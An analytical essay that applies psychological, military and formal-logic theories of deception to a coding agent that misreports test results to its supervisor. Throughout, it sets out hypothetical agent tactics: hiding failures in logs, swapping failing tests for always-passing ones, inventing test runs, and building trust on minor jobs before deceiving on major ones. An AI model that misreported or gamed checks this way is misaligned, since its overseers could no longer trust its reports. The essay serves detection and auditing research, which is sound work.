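In the late 1980s, McCornack presented people with awkward situations that had led others to lie and asked what they would say, rather than telling them to lie as in other experiments. He expected to sort the answers into truths and lies, but most mixed true and false elements.

McCornack drew on Grice, the philosopher whose idea of implicature helped Brower argue that Abraham had lied. Grice thought conversation works because people expect one another to give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. According to McCornack's information manipulation theory (1992), deceivers secretly violate one or more of these expectations while the listener assumes they are meeting them.

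| What the speaker manipulates | Example in the test-report case |
|---|---|
| Amount | "The eight core tests pass" |
| Truth | "All ten tests pass" |
| Relevance | Asked about the tests, the agent replies that the program now runs twice as fast |
| Clarity | "Testing went broadly as expected" |

The theory predicts that messages that break these expectations will seem more deceptive than plain, complete answers. Early experiments by McCornack, Levine and colleagues confirmed this, and people judged false statements the most deceptive. In a later study in Hong Kong, however, people judged false and irrelevant answers deceptive, but did not judge incomplete or unclear answers that way. These experiments measured what people call deceptive, which may differ from what deceives them. If a team trains a model on people's ratings of its honesty, the raters might penalize false statements more than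 omissions, and the model could learn to leave out failures.

The theory's larger weakness, as critics pointed out, is that it lists ways of altering information without explaining how the altered message produces a false belief. McCornack has since said that it is a useful way to describe deception but not really a theory.

In 2014 McCornack and colleagues published a second version with bolder predictions. They proposed that people deceive mostly by leaving out awkward information, and that this often takes less effort than telling the truth. They also proposed that people may begin a sentence with no intention to deceive and form that intention halfway through, when something awkward comes to mind. If so, a definition that requires the speaker to have planned the deception before speaking would miss many ordinary cases.

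### Does questioning expose a liar?

Interpersonal deception theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996, treats deception as a contest between two people. The deceiver makes up a story, supports it and tries to suppress any behaviour that would give it away. The target tries to hide any suspicion. Each adjusts to the other as they talk, so the theory predicts that liars will behave more strategically in conversation than in front of a camera. It also predicts that people will find a speaker more honest when they talk to the speaker than when they watch a recording.

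The evidence supports the prediction about trust. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people talking to the speaker judged about 65% of statements true, while onlookers judged about 56% true. But controlled experiments found no significant difference in how well the two groups told lies from truths. DePaulo was already a critic of the theory, but this result is hard to attribute to bias because it comes from 11 separate studies.

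Interpersonal deception theory has more trouble explaining why people are more likely to believe someone who has faced follow-up questions, even though they judge that person's honesty no more accurately. The theory can explain the extra trust if liars notice the questioner's doubts and improve their performance. But Levine reports that the effect also appears when observers hear identical answers with and without the questioning. The speaker can't have adapted in that case, so the extra trust must come from the listener.

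Better questions may help more. The cognitive-load approach, which the psychologist Aldert Vrij did much to develop, assumes that lying is hard work because a liar has to invent a story, remember it and watch how the listener reacts. An interviewer can make this harder by asking for the events in reverse order or asking questions the liar didn't prepare for. Truth-tellers should cope better because they can draw on their memories. This follows Hartwig and Bond's advice to make liars behave differently.

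Trials of the approach have had mixed results. *A Cognitive Approach to Lie Detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) pooled 14 studies that compared the approach with ordinary interviewing. Accuracy rose from 57% to 67% for truths and from 47% to 67% for lies. The paper also reported that overall accuracy rose from 56% to 71%. Since 71% can't be the average of 67% and 67%, these figures must come from partly different sets of studies, and the overall gain is probably smaller than it looks. A later meta-analysis by Mac Giolla and Luke (2021) put accuracy with the approach at about 60%, only a few points above the usual 54%.

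McCornack's second theory may explain the modest gains. If most deception consists of leaving something out, and this is easier than telling the truth, many deceivers won't be under extra strain. The cognitive-load approach should work best on people who have to invent a whole story.

### What carries over to machines?

Cues that depend on guilt or fear have no clear counterpart in a language model, and cues that depend on effort probably don't either. A model has little trouble recounting a made-up test run backwards, and it can supply as many details as the questioner wants. So the number of details, which may be the best cue in people, would be a poor one in a coding agent. Engineers might still find signs peculiar to a model, but ten Brinke's experience is a good reason to test those signs on new kinds of lies before relying on them.

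Unexpected questions could still be useful when an auditor can check the answers against evidence. If an agent claims to have run ten tests, the auditor can ask what the seventh one printed and compare the answer with the log. This works whether or not the agent finds the question difficult, and it is closer to how people discover lies outside the laboratory.

Truth-default theory applies as much to a report's reader as to its writer. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to people's dealings with AI and begins with students who used references that AI had made up. A supervisor who has read fifty accurate reports will probably accept the next one without thinking. Asking her to be more suspicious would make her doubt accurate reports too, so it seems better to have software check every report against the log.

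The arithmetic of base rates applies to any judge and any speaker. Agents seriously misrepresent success in only around 2% of sessions, so false alarms are a serious problem for detectors of AI deception. The base rate may also be less stable than it is among people. One prolific liar can reach only so many listeners, but a company might run thousands of copies of the same agent, and an update that made it more likely to misrepresent its work would affect them all at once.

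Language models are also biased lie detectors. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine asked models to judge whether people were lying. In one setting, the models identified about 86% of lies but only about 20% of truths. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy would be 53%, which looks similar to human performance. If nine in ten statements were true, it would be about 26%. In other settings the models tended to believe people, as humans do, and newer models may have different biases. A developer who wants one model to check another's reports should therefore measure the checking model's accuracy on truths and lies separately.

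McCornack's four ways of misleading apply to AI most easily, because they describe messages rather than the speaker's feelings. An auditor can compare a report with the log and check whether it leaves out a failure, states something false, changes the subject or uses vague wording. This would catch a report such as "the eight core tests pass". The list still doesn't define deception, because every summary leaves something out. The auditor also has to find out which omissions give readers a false belief.

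McCornack's experiment also suggests a problem with test sets built by instructing a model to lie. Such instructions make labelling easy, as they do in psychology, but they tend to produce plain falsehoods. When McCornack left people to choose their own words, they mostly mixed truth with falsehood. A detector that does well on instructed lies might do much worse on the reports that agents write when nobody has told them to deceive.

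## What does military strategy teach about how deception works?

Psychologists usually study lies one person tells another in a laboratory. Military planners deceive whole armies, often for months and without saying anything, to change what an enemy does. Writers on strategy therefore treat deception as a plan to influence someone's actions, with a false belief as one step in the plan. Some AI researchers have expressed this approach mathematically for agents that move rather than speak.

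### Hiding the real and showing the false

In *Cheating* (1982), the strategists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality". Unlike the traditional philosophical definition, theirs doesn't require the deceiver to believe or intend anything. They count a chameleon that changes colour as a deceiver, although they are more interested in people, who deceive on purpose.

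They divide deception into hiding something real and showing something false, with three ways of doing each. A deceiver can hide something by blending it into its background (masking), making it look like something else (repackaging) or, if the target already knows it is there, blurring its details (dazzling). A deceiver can show something false by copying features of a real thing (mimicking), making up a new one (inventing) or offering an extra possibility that draws attention away (decoying). Showing always involves some hiding, because a target who believes in the false thing overlooks the real one.

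The Allies used all six methods when they landed in Normandy in June 1944. The German command expected the main attack near Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and the Allies tried to strengthen that belief. Bell and Whaley class General Montgomery's double as mimicking, and rubber tanks and dummy radio traffic as inventing. The table applies their definitions to other well-known parts of the plan, and to a coding agent whose program has failed two of its ten tests.

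| Tactic | Normandy, 1944 | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The Allies camouflaged the camps of the assault troops | It buries the two failures in thousands of lines of log |
| Repackaging | Double agents described the landings as a diversion before the main attack | It files the failures under "formatting warnings" |
| Dazzling | The Allies jammed German radar | It gives several conflicting test counts |
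| Mimicking | An actor played Montgomery in Gibraltar | It replaces each failing test with one of the same name that always passes |
| Inventing | A non-existent army group gathered opposite Calais | It describes a test run that never took place |
| Decoying | Bombers hit the Calais area harder than Normandy | It draws attention to a spelling mistake in a menu |

Some of these tactics don't require a false statement, and Bell and Whaley cite the adage that truth is the safest lie. Decoying even covers Augustine's example of the betrayer on the road, who misled his hearer by telling the truth.

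The six categories make a good checklist but a poor labelling scheme, because a labeller has to know the purpose of an act to categorize it. Bell and Whaley call it masking when Mongol horsemen raised dust to conceal their numbers, but mimicking when a general raises dust to suggest an army that isn't there. They also hold that anything outside the six categories is not a true deception, which protects their list from counterexamples.

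They use the same general to explain how a deception works. He tells a captain to go left and stir up dust, and a major to wait an hour and attack on the right. The dust is the ruse, and it reaches the enemy through a channel, here sight. If the enemy takes the dust for an army and sends troops to meet it, the major attacks a weakened position. The general plans backwards from the victory he wants, but he can't control how the enemy responds to the dust. The enemy may not notice it, may not believe it, or may believe it and do something unexpected.

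A philosopher counts the deception as a success once the enemy believes the fake army is real, but the general also needs the enemy to move off the right. Engineers could record both what the supervisor came to believe and whether she shipped the program.

### How often does deception succeed?

The best-known historical evidence comes from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which collects cases of surprise and deception in war from 1914 to 1968. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) summarises 68 of them. Attempts at deception succeeded 91% of the time. In 79% of the cases, the deceiver exploited something the target already believed. Nobody kept their plans perfectly secret, and the target had some warning in every case.

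In ten cases, detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy accepted all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. It therefore judged only one set in ten correctly, when tossing a coin would have got about five right. Ten cases are too few to show that people usually do worse than chance, but they suggest that a deception may survive even a complete leak of the real plans.

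The 91% success rate is probably much too high because of how Whaley found his cases. Only six came to his attention already labelled as deception. For the rest, his rule of thumb was to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. A deception that fails often surprises nobody, so this method would tend to miss it. Suppose generals attempted 200 deceptions and half worked. A historian who found 90 of the successes and nine of the failures would record a success rate of 91%, although the true rate was 50%.

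Whaley knew that this kind of evidence is hard to check. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had surveyed more than 280 campaigns and found only six in which a direct advance on the enemy's main army brought a decisive result. Whaley, who admired him, pointed out that Liddell Hart never published his list of campaigns or his classification of each one, so nobody could test the conclusion.

### Why do people keep a false belief?

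Heuer, a specialist in intelligence analysis, uses findings from experimental psychology to explain why deception succeeds. People tend to see what they expect, and they form impressions quickly but change them slowly. Intelligence analysts are especially vulnerable because they start work on a problem when the evidence is still vague and then receive more in small pieces. No single piece is strong enough to overturn their first impression, so they interpret each piece to fit it and seldom look at the evidence as a whole. Once they have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation also have a stake in defending it.

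A belief can outlast the evidence for it. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The researchers told some of them, at random, that they were good at this and others that they were bad. People went on believing this feedback even after the researchers admitted they had made it up. Heuer also describes an attempt by British intelligence to discredit a German agent it had turned, to make its other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that the agent was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

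It is therefore much easier to strengthen a false belief, as the Allies did with the German belief that the invasion would come at Calais, than to create one. This is another reason to count sustaining a false belief as deception.

As in the laboratory, suspicion makes people doubt true reports as well as false ones. Analysts then rely more on what they already believed and are most likely to dismiss reports that contradict it, which may be the true ones. They may also see deception where there is none. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came to make peace. Heuer thinks deception is a tempting explanation for confusing events because it makes them look orderly and can fit almost any evidence.

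Heuer recommends listing several explanations and asking how likely the evidence would be under each. Evidence is informative only if those likelihoods differ. A supervisor would expect the report "all ten tests pass" from an agent whose program works, but also from one that always reports success, so she learns little from it. She would learn more from a complete test log, because an agent that hadn't run the tests would be less likely to have one. Heuer also advises analysts to ask what evidence they should be seeing but aren't, since people rarely notice what is missing.

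Most of this rests on laboratory experiments. Heuer checked the findings informally with experienced analysts, who recognised them, but he concedes that it is hard to prove that a bias caused any particular intelligence failure.

### Modelling the opponent's model

Heuer's deceivers need to know what the target believes about the world, and sometimes also what the target believes about them. The Soviet scholar Vladimir Lefebvre studied this problem from the 1960s as reflexive control, in which one side gives the other reasons to make a decision that suits the first side.

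Lefebvre used a simple algebra to describe how each side sees a situation and how it thinks the other side sees it. If *T* is the situation, then *Tx* is how X sees it, and *Txy* is how Y thinks X sees it. Y decides what to do based on *Ty* (how Y sees the situation), *Txy* and what Y wants. X can therefore change any one of these to steer Y's own reasoning toward the decision X wants.

Writers on reflexive control often illustrate it with the story of Brother Rabbit, who begs Brother Fox not to throw him into the briar patch. Rabbit is safe among the briars. Fox wants to hurt him and now thinks Rabbit dreads the briars, so he throws him in and Rabbit escapes. To plant this false *Txy*, Rabbit had to predict what Fox would infer from his begging. This takes a good theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants.

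A coding agent might do something similar without saying anything false. Suppose it tells its supervisor about a spelling mistake in a menu because it expects her to think that an agent so open about small faults would have mentioned large ones. She then decides not to rerun the tests. An auditor who checked the agent's admission against the program would find it accurate.

Reflexive control covers more than deception. Lists of its methods include exhausting and intimidating an enemy, and an army can intimidate its enemy by showing real weapons. Reflexive control therefore doesn't define deception, although it does describe how someone might choose what to say or show. It also requires detailed knowledge of the opponent, and some critics have called its practical claims pseudoscientific. It is also unclear where the nesting should stop, since Fox could have wondered why Rabbit was begging.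 Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

### When should a deceiver act?

Some deceptions work only once. If a double agent sends the enemy a false report about an invasion, the enemy may stop trusting him when the troops land somewhere else. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed when a rational actor should use a resource like this agent. Using it may expose it, but the enemy may also discover it while the actor waits for a better occasion.

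The reasoning is easiest to follow if we assume that using the resource always exposes it. Let *s* be what the deceiver would gain by using it now, and let *p* be the chance that it survives until the next opportunity if the deceiver waits. The value *V* of having the resource is then

*V* = E[max(*s*, *pV*)],

where E means the average over all the values that *s* might take. The deceiver should act only when *s* is greater than *pV*, the value of waiting. Suppose that the stakes at each opportunity are as unpredictable as the roll of a die. If the resource has a 90% chance of surviving each wait, the deceiver should hold out for a five or a six. If it has only a 50% chance, the deceiver should use it on anything above a one.

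A patient deceiver behaves honestly in minor matters, so anyone watching learns to expect more honesty. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better technology for observing an opponent might increase the potential for surprise, presumably because people rely more on what they can observe.

By the same reasoning, an agent that has reported honestly on a hundred small jobs might still deceive its supervisor on an important one. To do this, it would have to be able to plan across jobs, tell which ones matter and expect to lose something if caught. Overstated reports from today's coding agents don't fit this pattern very well, because they turn up on ordinary tasks, where a patient deceiver would report honestly to build trust. They look more like a habit of ending on good news. Still, a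 record of honest reports on low-stakes work is weak evidence of what an agent would do when more was at stake.

### Deceptive planning in AI

Whaley explained why ambiguity helps an attacker. A defender who sees only one possible objective will guard it. If two look equally likely, the defender guesses right half the time, and with three, a third of the time. An attacker who wants better odds has to make a false objective look more likely than the real one. AI researchers have since worked out how to compute the effects of both ambiguity and misdirection for an agent moving across a map.

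Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina did this in 2017 by applying Bell and Whaley's theory to path planning. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, summarise their method. An observing program knows the agent's possible destinations but not which one is real. It assumes that the agent takes efficient routes, so a destination becomes less likely the further the agent strays from the best route there. A step is deceptive if at least one false destination *g* now looks as likely as the real one, *r*, or more so:

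P(*r* | path so far) ≤ P(*g* | path so far).

A path hides the real destination when a false destination, *g*, looks equally likely, and it shows a false one when *g* looks more likely. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real destination looks most likely. Masters and Sardina scored a path partly by the distance the agent still had to travel from that point.

Liu and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The reward function sets those rewards and so determines the agent's goals. They therefore tried to stop an observer from working out which of several reward functions an agent had learned from. They note that computer scientists have had to widen the usual definition of deception to cover machines that have no beliefs. For this reason, they start from Bell and Whaley's definition, "distortion of perceived reality".

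In their example, a driver in Paris has three possible destinations and takes a road that makes some progress towards all three without being the best route to any. To find such routes, their ambiguity method calculates how likely each goal would look to an observer after each possible action. Among the actions that make progress towards the real goal, it chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

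*H* = −Σ P(*g* | path so far) log₂ P(*g* | path so far),

where the sum covers all the possible goals, including the real one. Three equally likely goals give an entropy of 1.58 bits, and two give 1 bit. If the observer is certain, the entropy is zero. The method drops a false goal from the sum once an action would clearly lead away from it, which saves the agent from zigzagging between destinations.

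Another method, the irrationality model, mixes progress towards the real goal with movements that make little sense for any goal. To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues took the probability of the most likely false goal, subtracted that of the real goal, and averaged the result along each path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity method −0.16 and the strongest version of the irrationality model −0.009. The deceptive agents revealed less, but on average the real goal still looked slightly more likely than any false one, so they were mostly hiding the truth rather than showing something false. The strongest irrational agent also sometimes took a path more than four times as long as necessary.

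The researchers then showed 69 people partial paths and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The deceptive paths generally made people less accurate, and still misled them after they had seen three-quarters of the route. But people also misjudged the honest agent early on, and tended to think a false destination was more likely than the real one. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected a trick, which would fit Heuer's warning that suspicion makes people see deception where there is none.

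The difference between the real and false goals is a better measure of deception than entropy, because it compares what the observer thinks with the truth. Entropy measures uncertainty, and an observer who gives each of three destinations a one-third chance is uncertain but not mistaken. Hiding can cause a false belief, as when a camouflaged camp makes a pilot think a wood is empty, but it can also just keep a secret.

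A team that surveys programmers about a coding report could use the same measure by asking how likely it is that a test failed, rather than whether one did. Suppose two tests failed. A vague report that leaves readers thinking a failure is 50% likely has hidden the failures, while one that leaves them thinking it is 2% likely has given them a false belief.

### How well does strategy fit AI?

The researchers in these experiments wrote the rule that makes the agent hard to interpret, so nobody has to guess whether it is deceiving on purpose. A language model has no such rule for an auditor to inspect. Bell and Whaley's definition leaves out intention but, as with the clouds of dust, nobody can apply their labels without knowing the intention.

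Strategists also assume that both sides know they have an adversary. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, argues that a successful deceiver must understand how the target sees the world. But a coding agent may work for thousands of supervisors with different habits and know little about any of them. A supervisor, in turn, doesn't know whether she is dealing with an opponent, a careless worker or a program that has learned a bad habit. If she reads its reports as a general reads enemy movements, she will probably mistake accidents for plans. Heuer warns that people already make this mistake with foreign governments.

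The literature is more useful for deceiving than for detecting deception. Bell and Whaley present analysis as the mirror image of planning, but an analyst has to infer the goal the planner started with from whatever information the planner lets through. People who design deceptions still use Bell and Whaley's framework. Pappa and Dirie (2025), for instance, start from it in a practitioners' paper on cyber security.

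Engineers can use it in the same way, to design tests. A team could write several examples of each of the six tactics for coding agents, including some where the agent alters files instead of saying anything false, and run its detector on all of them. The detector might catch every invented test run but miss every case where the agent replaced a failing test with another of the same name, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

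## What happens when the philosophical definition is written in formal logic?

The strategists' formulas measure how wrong an observer is but leave out what the deceiver believes or wants. The traditional philosophical definition depends on both. Logicians can write beliefs and intentions as symbols, which lets them state the definition exactly and prove things about it. Some have gone on to build programs that plan deceptions.

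### Writing down beliefs and intentions

Ordinary logic records whether a sentence is true. That isn't enough to describe a liar, whose words and beliefs differ. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, therefore add three operators. If *a* is the coding agent, *s* is its supervisor and *p* is any sentence, then:

- Bₐ*p* means that the agent believes *p*.
- Iₐ*p* means that the agent intends *p* to be true.
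- Cₐₛ*p* means that the agent communicates *p* to the supervisor, in words or otherwise.

The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if... then". Their position matters, because Bₐ¬*p* means the agent believes *p* is false, while ¬Bₐ*p* means only that it doesn't believe *p*. An agent that never ran its tests and has no belief about the result fits only the second formula. One operator can also go inside another, so IₐBₛ*p* means the agent intends the supervisor to believe *p*.

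In this logic, an agent believes *p* if and only if *p* is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Under its rules, no agent believes a contradiction, and every agent knows what it does and doesn't believe.

### Four kinds of dishonesty

Sakama and colleagues define three kinds of dishonesty in one line each. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say without caring whether it is true.

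| Kind | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cₐₛ*p* ∧ Bₐ¬*p* ∧ IₐBₛ*p* | The agent says *p*, believes *p* is false and intends the supervisor to believe *p* |
| Bullshit | Cₐₛ*p* ∧ ¬Bₐ*p* ∧ ¬Bₐ¬*p* | The agent says *p* but believes neither *p* nor its opposite |
| Withholding information | ¬Cₐₛ*p* ∧ Bₐ*p* ∧ Iₐ¬Bₛ*p* | The agent believes *p*, doesn't say it and intends the supervisor not to believe it |

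If *p* is "all ten tests pass", the first row is the lie in the test-report case, and the second covers the agent that never ran its tests. Bullshit doesn't require the speaker to intend that the listener believe *p*. For example, a consultant paid by the hour may not care which advice the client believes. A salesperson on commission does care, and for such cases the paper adds IₐBₛ*p* to define "intentional bullshit".

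The fourth kind, the half-truth, takes more symbols. Let *q* be "the eight core tests pass". The agent tells a half-truth if all of the following hold:

- Cₐₛ*q* ∧ Bₐ*q* ∧ IₐBₛ*q*: it says that the core tests pass, believes it and intends the supervisor to believe it.
- ¬BₐBₛ*p*: it doesn't think she already believes that all ten pass.
- BₐBₛ(*q* → *p*): it thinks she believes that if the core tests pass, they all do.
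- Bₐ¬*p* ∧ ¬Cₐₛ¬*p*: it believes that not all ten pass, and doesn't say so.
- IₐBₛ*p*: it intends her to believe that all ten pass.

Writing the definition out this way exposes two faults. The second condition, like the traditional definition, leaves out reports that only sustain a false belief. The third may misdescribe how she reasons. She probably infers that the other tests passed because the agent would have mentioned a failure, not because passing the core tests guarantees it. That inference from the agent's silence fits withholding better.

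The definition of lying also misses some cases. Suppose a crime boss knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this. He can only intend the agent to think that the boss believes it, which is written IₐBₛBₐ*p*. Sakama and colleagues follow Mahon in accepting either this intention or the intention that the hearer believe the statement itself. Neither intention covers a defendant who says "I am innocent" to a court that knows he is guilty.

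### What the logic can prove

One theorem says that anyone who lies that *p* also withholds the information that *p* is false. The proof takes three steps:

1. The agent says *p*. The logic doesn't let anyone communicate a contradiction, so the agent isn't also saying ¬*p*. This gives ¬Cₐₛ¬*p*.
2. The agent believes ¬*p*, by the definition of a lie.
3. The agent intends the supervisor to believe *p*. Nobody who believes *p* also believes ¬*p*, so it intends her not to believe ¬*p*. This gives Iₐ¬Bₛ¬*p*.

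Together these are the definition of withholding ¬*p*. A similar proof works for the half-truth. "All ten tests pass" and "the eight core tests pass" therefore both withhold the fact that some tests failed, and a search for false statements would miss this shared feature. An auditor who wants one label for both could look for withheld failures, but that label would not cover the agent that never ran its tests, since it has no belief to withhold.

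Another theorem is that an agent that lies about one thing and is sincere about another has lied about the two taken together. But lying about the two together does not imply lying about each. For example, a job applicant who claims skill in typing and technical writing, but has only the first, has lied about the pair without lying about typing.

The paper also ranks the four kinds. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit and bullshit to lying, and should tell the smallest lie that will do. The paper proposes these maxims without proving them, arguing that bigger lies are easier to detect and that an agent caught in a half-truth can perhaps still be trusted not to lie. The second argument holds only if the agent follows the maxims. The ranking is also based on the speaker's words and not on the damage done. A supervisor who ships faulty software after hearing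 a half-truth is no better off than if the agent had lied.

None of the four definitions includes what the supervisor ends up believing, so none defines deception. To define it, Sakama and colleagues sketch another symbol, ⇒, which means that one thing brings about another. Deception by lying is then LIE ⇒ Bₛ*p*, where LIE is the formula in the table. This definition doesn't require *p* to be false, though adding ¬*p* would fix that. Without ¬*p*, if the agent relies on an old log and all ten tests now pass, the supervisor counts as deceived even though the belief she has gained is true.

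Such slips seem to be common. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) checked a range of logical definitions against criteria from philosophy. One definition of lying, by Sakama, met them all. No definition of deception did, and the best three each lacked one condition. This is fairly encouraging for formalisation, because a missing condition in a formula is easy to find and add.

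### How a lie changes the hearer's beliefs

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as an action that changes one state of belief into another, whereas the definitions so far describe a single moment. It leaves out intention, so lying that *p* requires only that the speaker believe ¬*p*. This definition is closer to Aquinas's than to Mahon's. A speaker who says *p* is truthful if they believe *p*, and bluffing if they believe neither *p* nor ¬*p*.

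All three announcements affect a trusting hearer in the same way. When the agent says "all ten tests pass", the supervisor rules out every possibility in which the agent doesn't believe that they pass. If she assumes the agent knows its own results, the tests pass in every remaining possibility, so she believes that they do. If she thinks the agent could have misread the log, she concludes only that it believes what it said. The agent's own beliefs about the tests don't change.

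Van Ditmarsch puts the effect of a lie into an axiom. With [!ₐ*p*] for "after the agent truthfully announces *p*" and [¡ₐ*p*] for "after the agent lies that *p*", it reads

[¡ₐ*p*]Bₛ*r* ↔ (Bₐ¬*p* → Bₛ[!ₐ*p*]*r*),

where ↔ means "if and only if". In words, when the agent is in a position to lie that *p*, the supervisor will believe *r* after the lie just in case she believes that *r* would hold after a truthful announcement. She can't tell the two apart. A matching axiom for the speaker says that the liar knows it is a lie.

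The formal treatment gets harder when the hearer already believes the opposite of what she is told. The published version, *Dynamics of lying*, names three types of hearer. The table shows how each responds when told that all ten tests pass, assuming she trusts the agent to know.

| Hearer | If she has no view yet | If she already believes that a test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes the report | Believes the report too, so her beliefs become inconsistent |
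| Sceptical | Believes the report | Rejects the report |
| Belief-revising | Believes the report | Gives up her old belief and accepts the report |

Van Ditmarsch takes an example from the film *The Invention of Lying*. A man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows a different balance, but she believes him, apologises for the computer error and pays him. A supervisor who trusts an agent's summary over its log does the same. Even the sceptic in this logic accepts anything she has no contrary belief about, so she is more like the people in Levine's truth-default theory than like an auditor.

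The method can also represent what people believe about each other. In one puzzle, Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, zero or above, and know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, which shows that she doesn't have 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. Anne reasons that he could know only if he had 1, so she says, sincerely but wrongly, that she knows his number. If she had 4, she would have realized that Bill couldn't know her number. Bill can therefore work out that she has 2, so his claim to know her number is now true.

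Coding agents can produce a simpler version of this. An agent might report that it has run the tests before running them. An auditor who checked that report against the finished log would mistakenly conclude that it was true when made, so she has to compare it with what the agent had done by that point.

### Programs that plan to deceive

None of van Ditmarsch's hearers believes the opposite of what he hears, as the man on Augustine's road does. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) includes such a hearer. It uses a belief-desire-intention design, in which a program chooses its actions using explicit records of its beliefs and desires. The deceiver also records the beliefs it attributes to its target, which gives it a simple theory of mind.

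Sarkadi's short 2018 paper *Deception* had outlined the plan that such a program follows. The deceiver wants its target to believe *q*. It believes that *p* is false and that the target believes *p* → *q*. It says *p* and lets the target infer *q*.

In the 2019 model, a car dealer called Donald believes that a BMW is unsafe but wants a customer, Ivan, to believe that he should buy it. Donald thinks Ivan believes that a safe car is worth buying. He simulates Ivan's reaction to each possible answer and finds that only "it is safe" leads Ivan to conclude that he should buy the car. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his picture of Ivan's mind. With all three at 0.8, the chance is 0.51. A reckless Donald lies if the chance is at least 0.25, so he tells Ivan the car is safe. Ivan is sceptical and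 believes people only if his trust in them is at least 0.75. His trust in Donald is 0.8, so he believes him and decides to buy.

In another run, Donald is now cautious and will lie only if his chance of success is at least 0.75. Ivan's trust is only 0.4, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and Donald tells the truth. Ivan distrusts him, assumes the opposite and still ends up with the false belief that Donald had wanted to give him. In the car example, Donald would admit that the BMW is unsafe and Ivan would buy it.

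Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and conclude that scepticism can be harmful. But the result comes from a rule they wrote into the model, that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what he is told. If Ivan had ignored Donald and checked the car, he would have been fine. "Unintended deception" also doesn't fit the paper's own definition of deception as an intention. The 0.26 is an illustration rather than a prediction, because the model takes the values for trust, skill and confidence as given.

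In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato also include what the target does. Their 2017 model uses the cognitive event calculus, a logic that adds times and events to beliefs, so that B(*a*, *t*, *p*) means that *a* believes *p* at time *t*. In their example, a robot with instructions to avoid conflict guards a laboratory and has the key. When a would-be thief asks for the key, the robot says that it gave it to the building's secretary. The thief concludes that the robot doesn't have the key and stops asking.

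Fowler and colleagues call this strategic deception, and define the term more narrowly than its usual sense of misleading someone for the effect it will have. The deceiver must state one falsehood to make the target believe another, in order to reach a goal. This definition excludes misleading truths and lies that the target believes but doesn't act on.

An automated reasoner proved in 12 lines that the robot deceives the thief, but the first five lines are assumptions, including the robot's intention to deceive and the false story about the secretary. The paper gives rules for rejecting bad stories, such as any that contradict what the thief already believes. It doesn't explain how the robot would think of a good one. A language model can do that easily, but unlike the robot, it has no explicit record of its beliefs and goals that anyone could read.

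### Does the logic fit a trained network?

Sakama and colleagues admit that the agents in their logic are "logically omniscient", meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose a coding agent believes that its program crashes on empty input and that the seventh test uses empty input, but never concludes that the seventh test will fail. It reports that all ten tests pass. In the logic, the agent does believe that the seventh test fails, so its report is a lie, although most people would call it an oversight.

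The same rule applies to communication, with worse results. Anyone who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it. An agent that attaches a thousand-page log has therefore told the supervisor about the two failures on the last page, and can't be withholding them. If the same agent writes "all ten tests pass" at the top, it has communicated a contradiction, which is impossible in this logic. Real agents can easily write such a report, and an auditor would particularly want to catch it.

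Logicians could probably repair these faults with weaker rules. It is harder to find out what an agent believes. In all these models, someone writes down the agent's beliefs first and then uses the logic to derive what follows. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* that FIPA-ACL, a standard language for software agents, has long had this problem. It allows a program to inform another of something only if the first program believes it, and nobody can check that belief from outside. Their own system compares a speaker's words with a list of the speaker's beliefs and leaves out the intention to deceive.

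Researchers who study language models have kept part of the notation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) counts a response as a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. This keeps Cₐₛ*p* ∧ Bₐ¬*p* from the logicians' definition of lying but drops the intention. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the line between strategic and reflexive deception also depends on the model's beliefs.

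*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) tried to connect the two more directly. It had six copies of a language model negotiate a $50,000 budget, with one acting as a saboteur that tried to frame an honest copy. A system with a belief operator identified the saboteur in all 15 runs, while a language model acting as judge identified it in 5. But separate tests of the parts showed that the improvement came from a component that compares statements for consistency, and the judge would have done as well with that component. The logic did keep the saboteur's accusations from lowering the honest copy's score, and it produced a record of which remarks had reduced trust in each agent.

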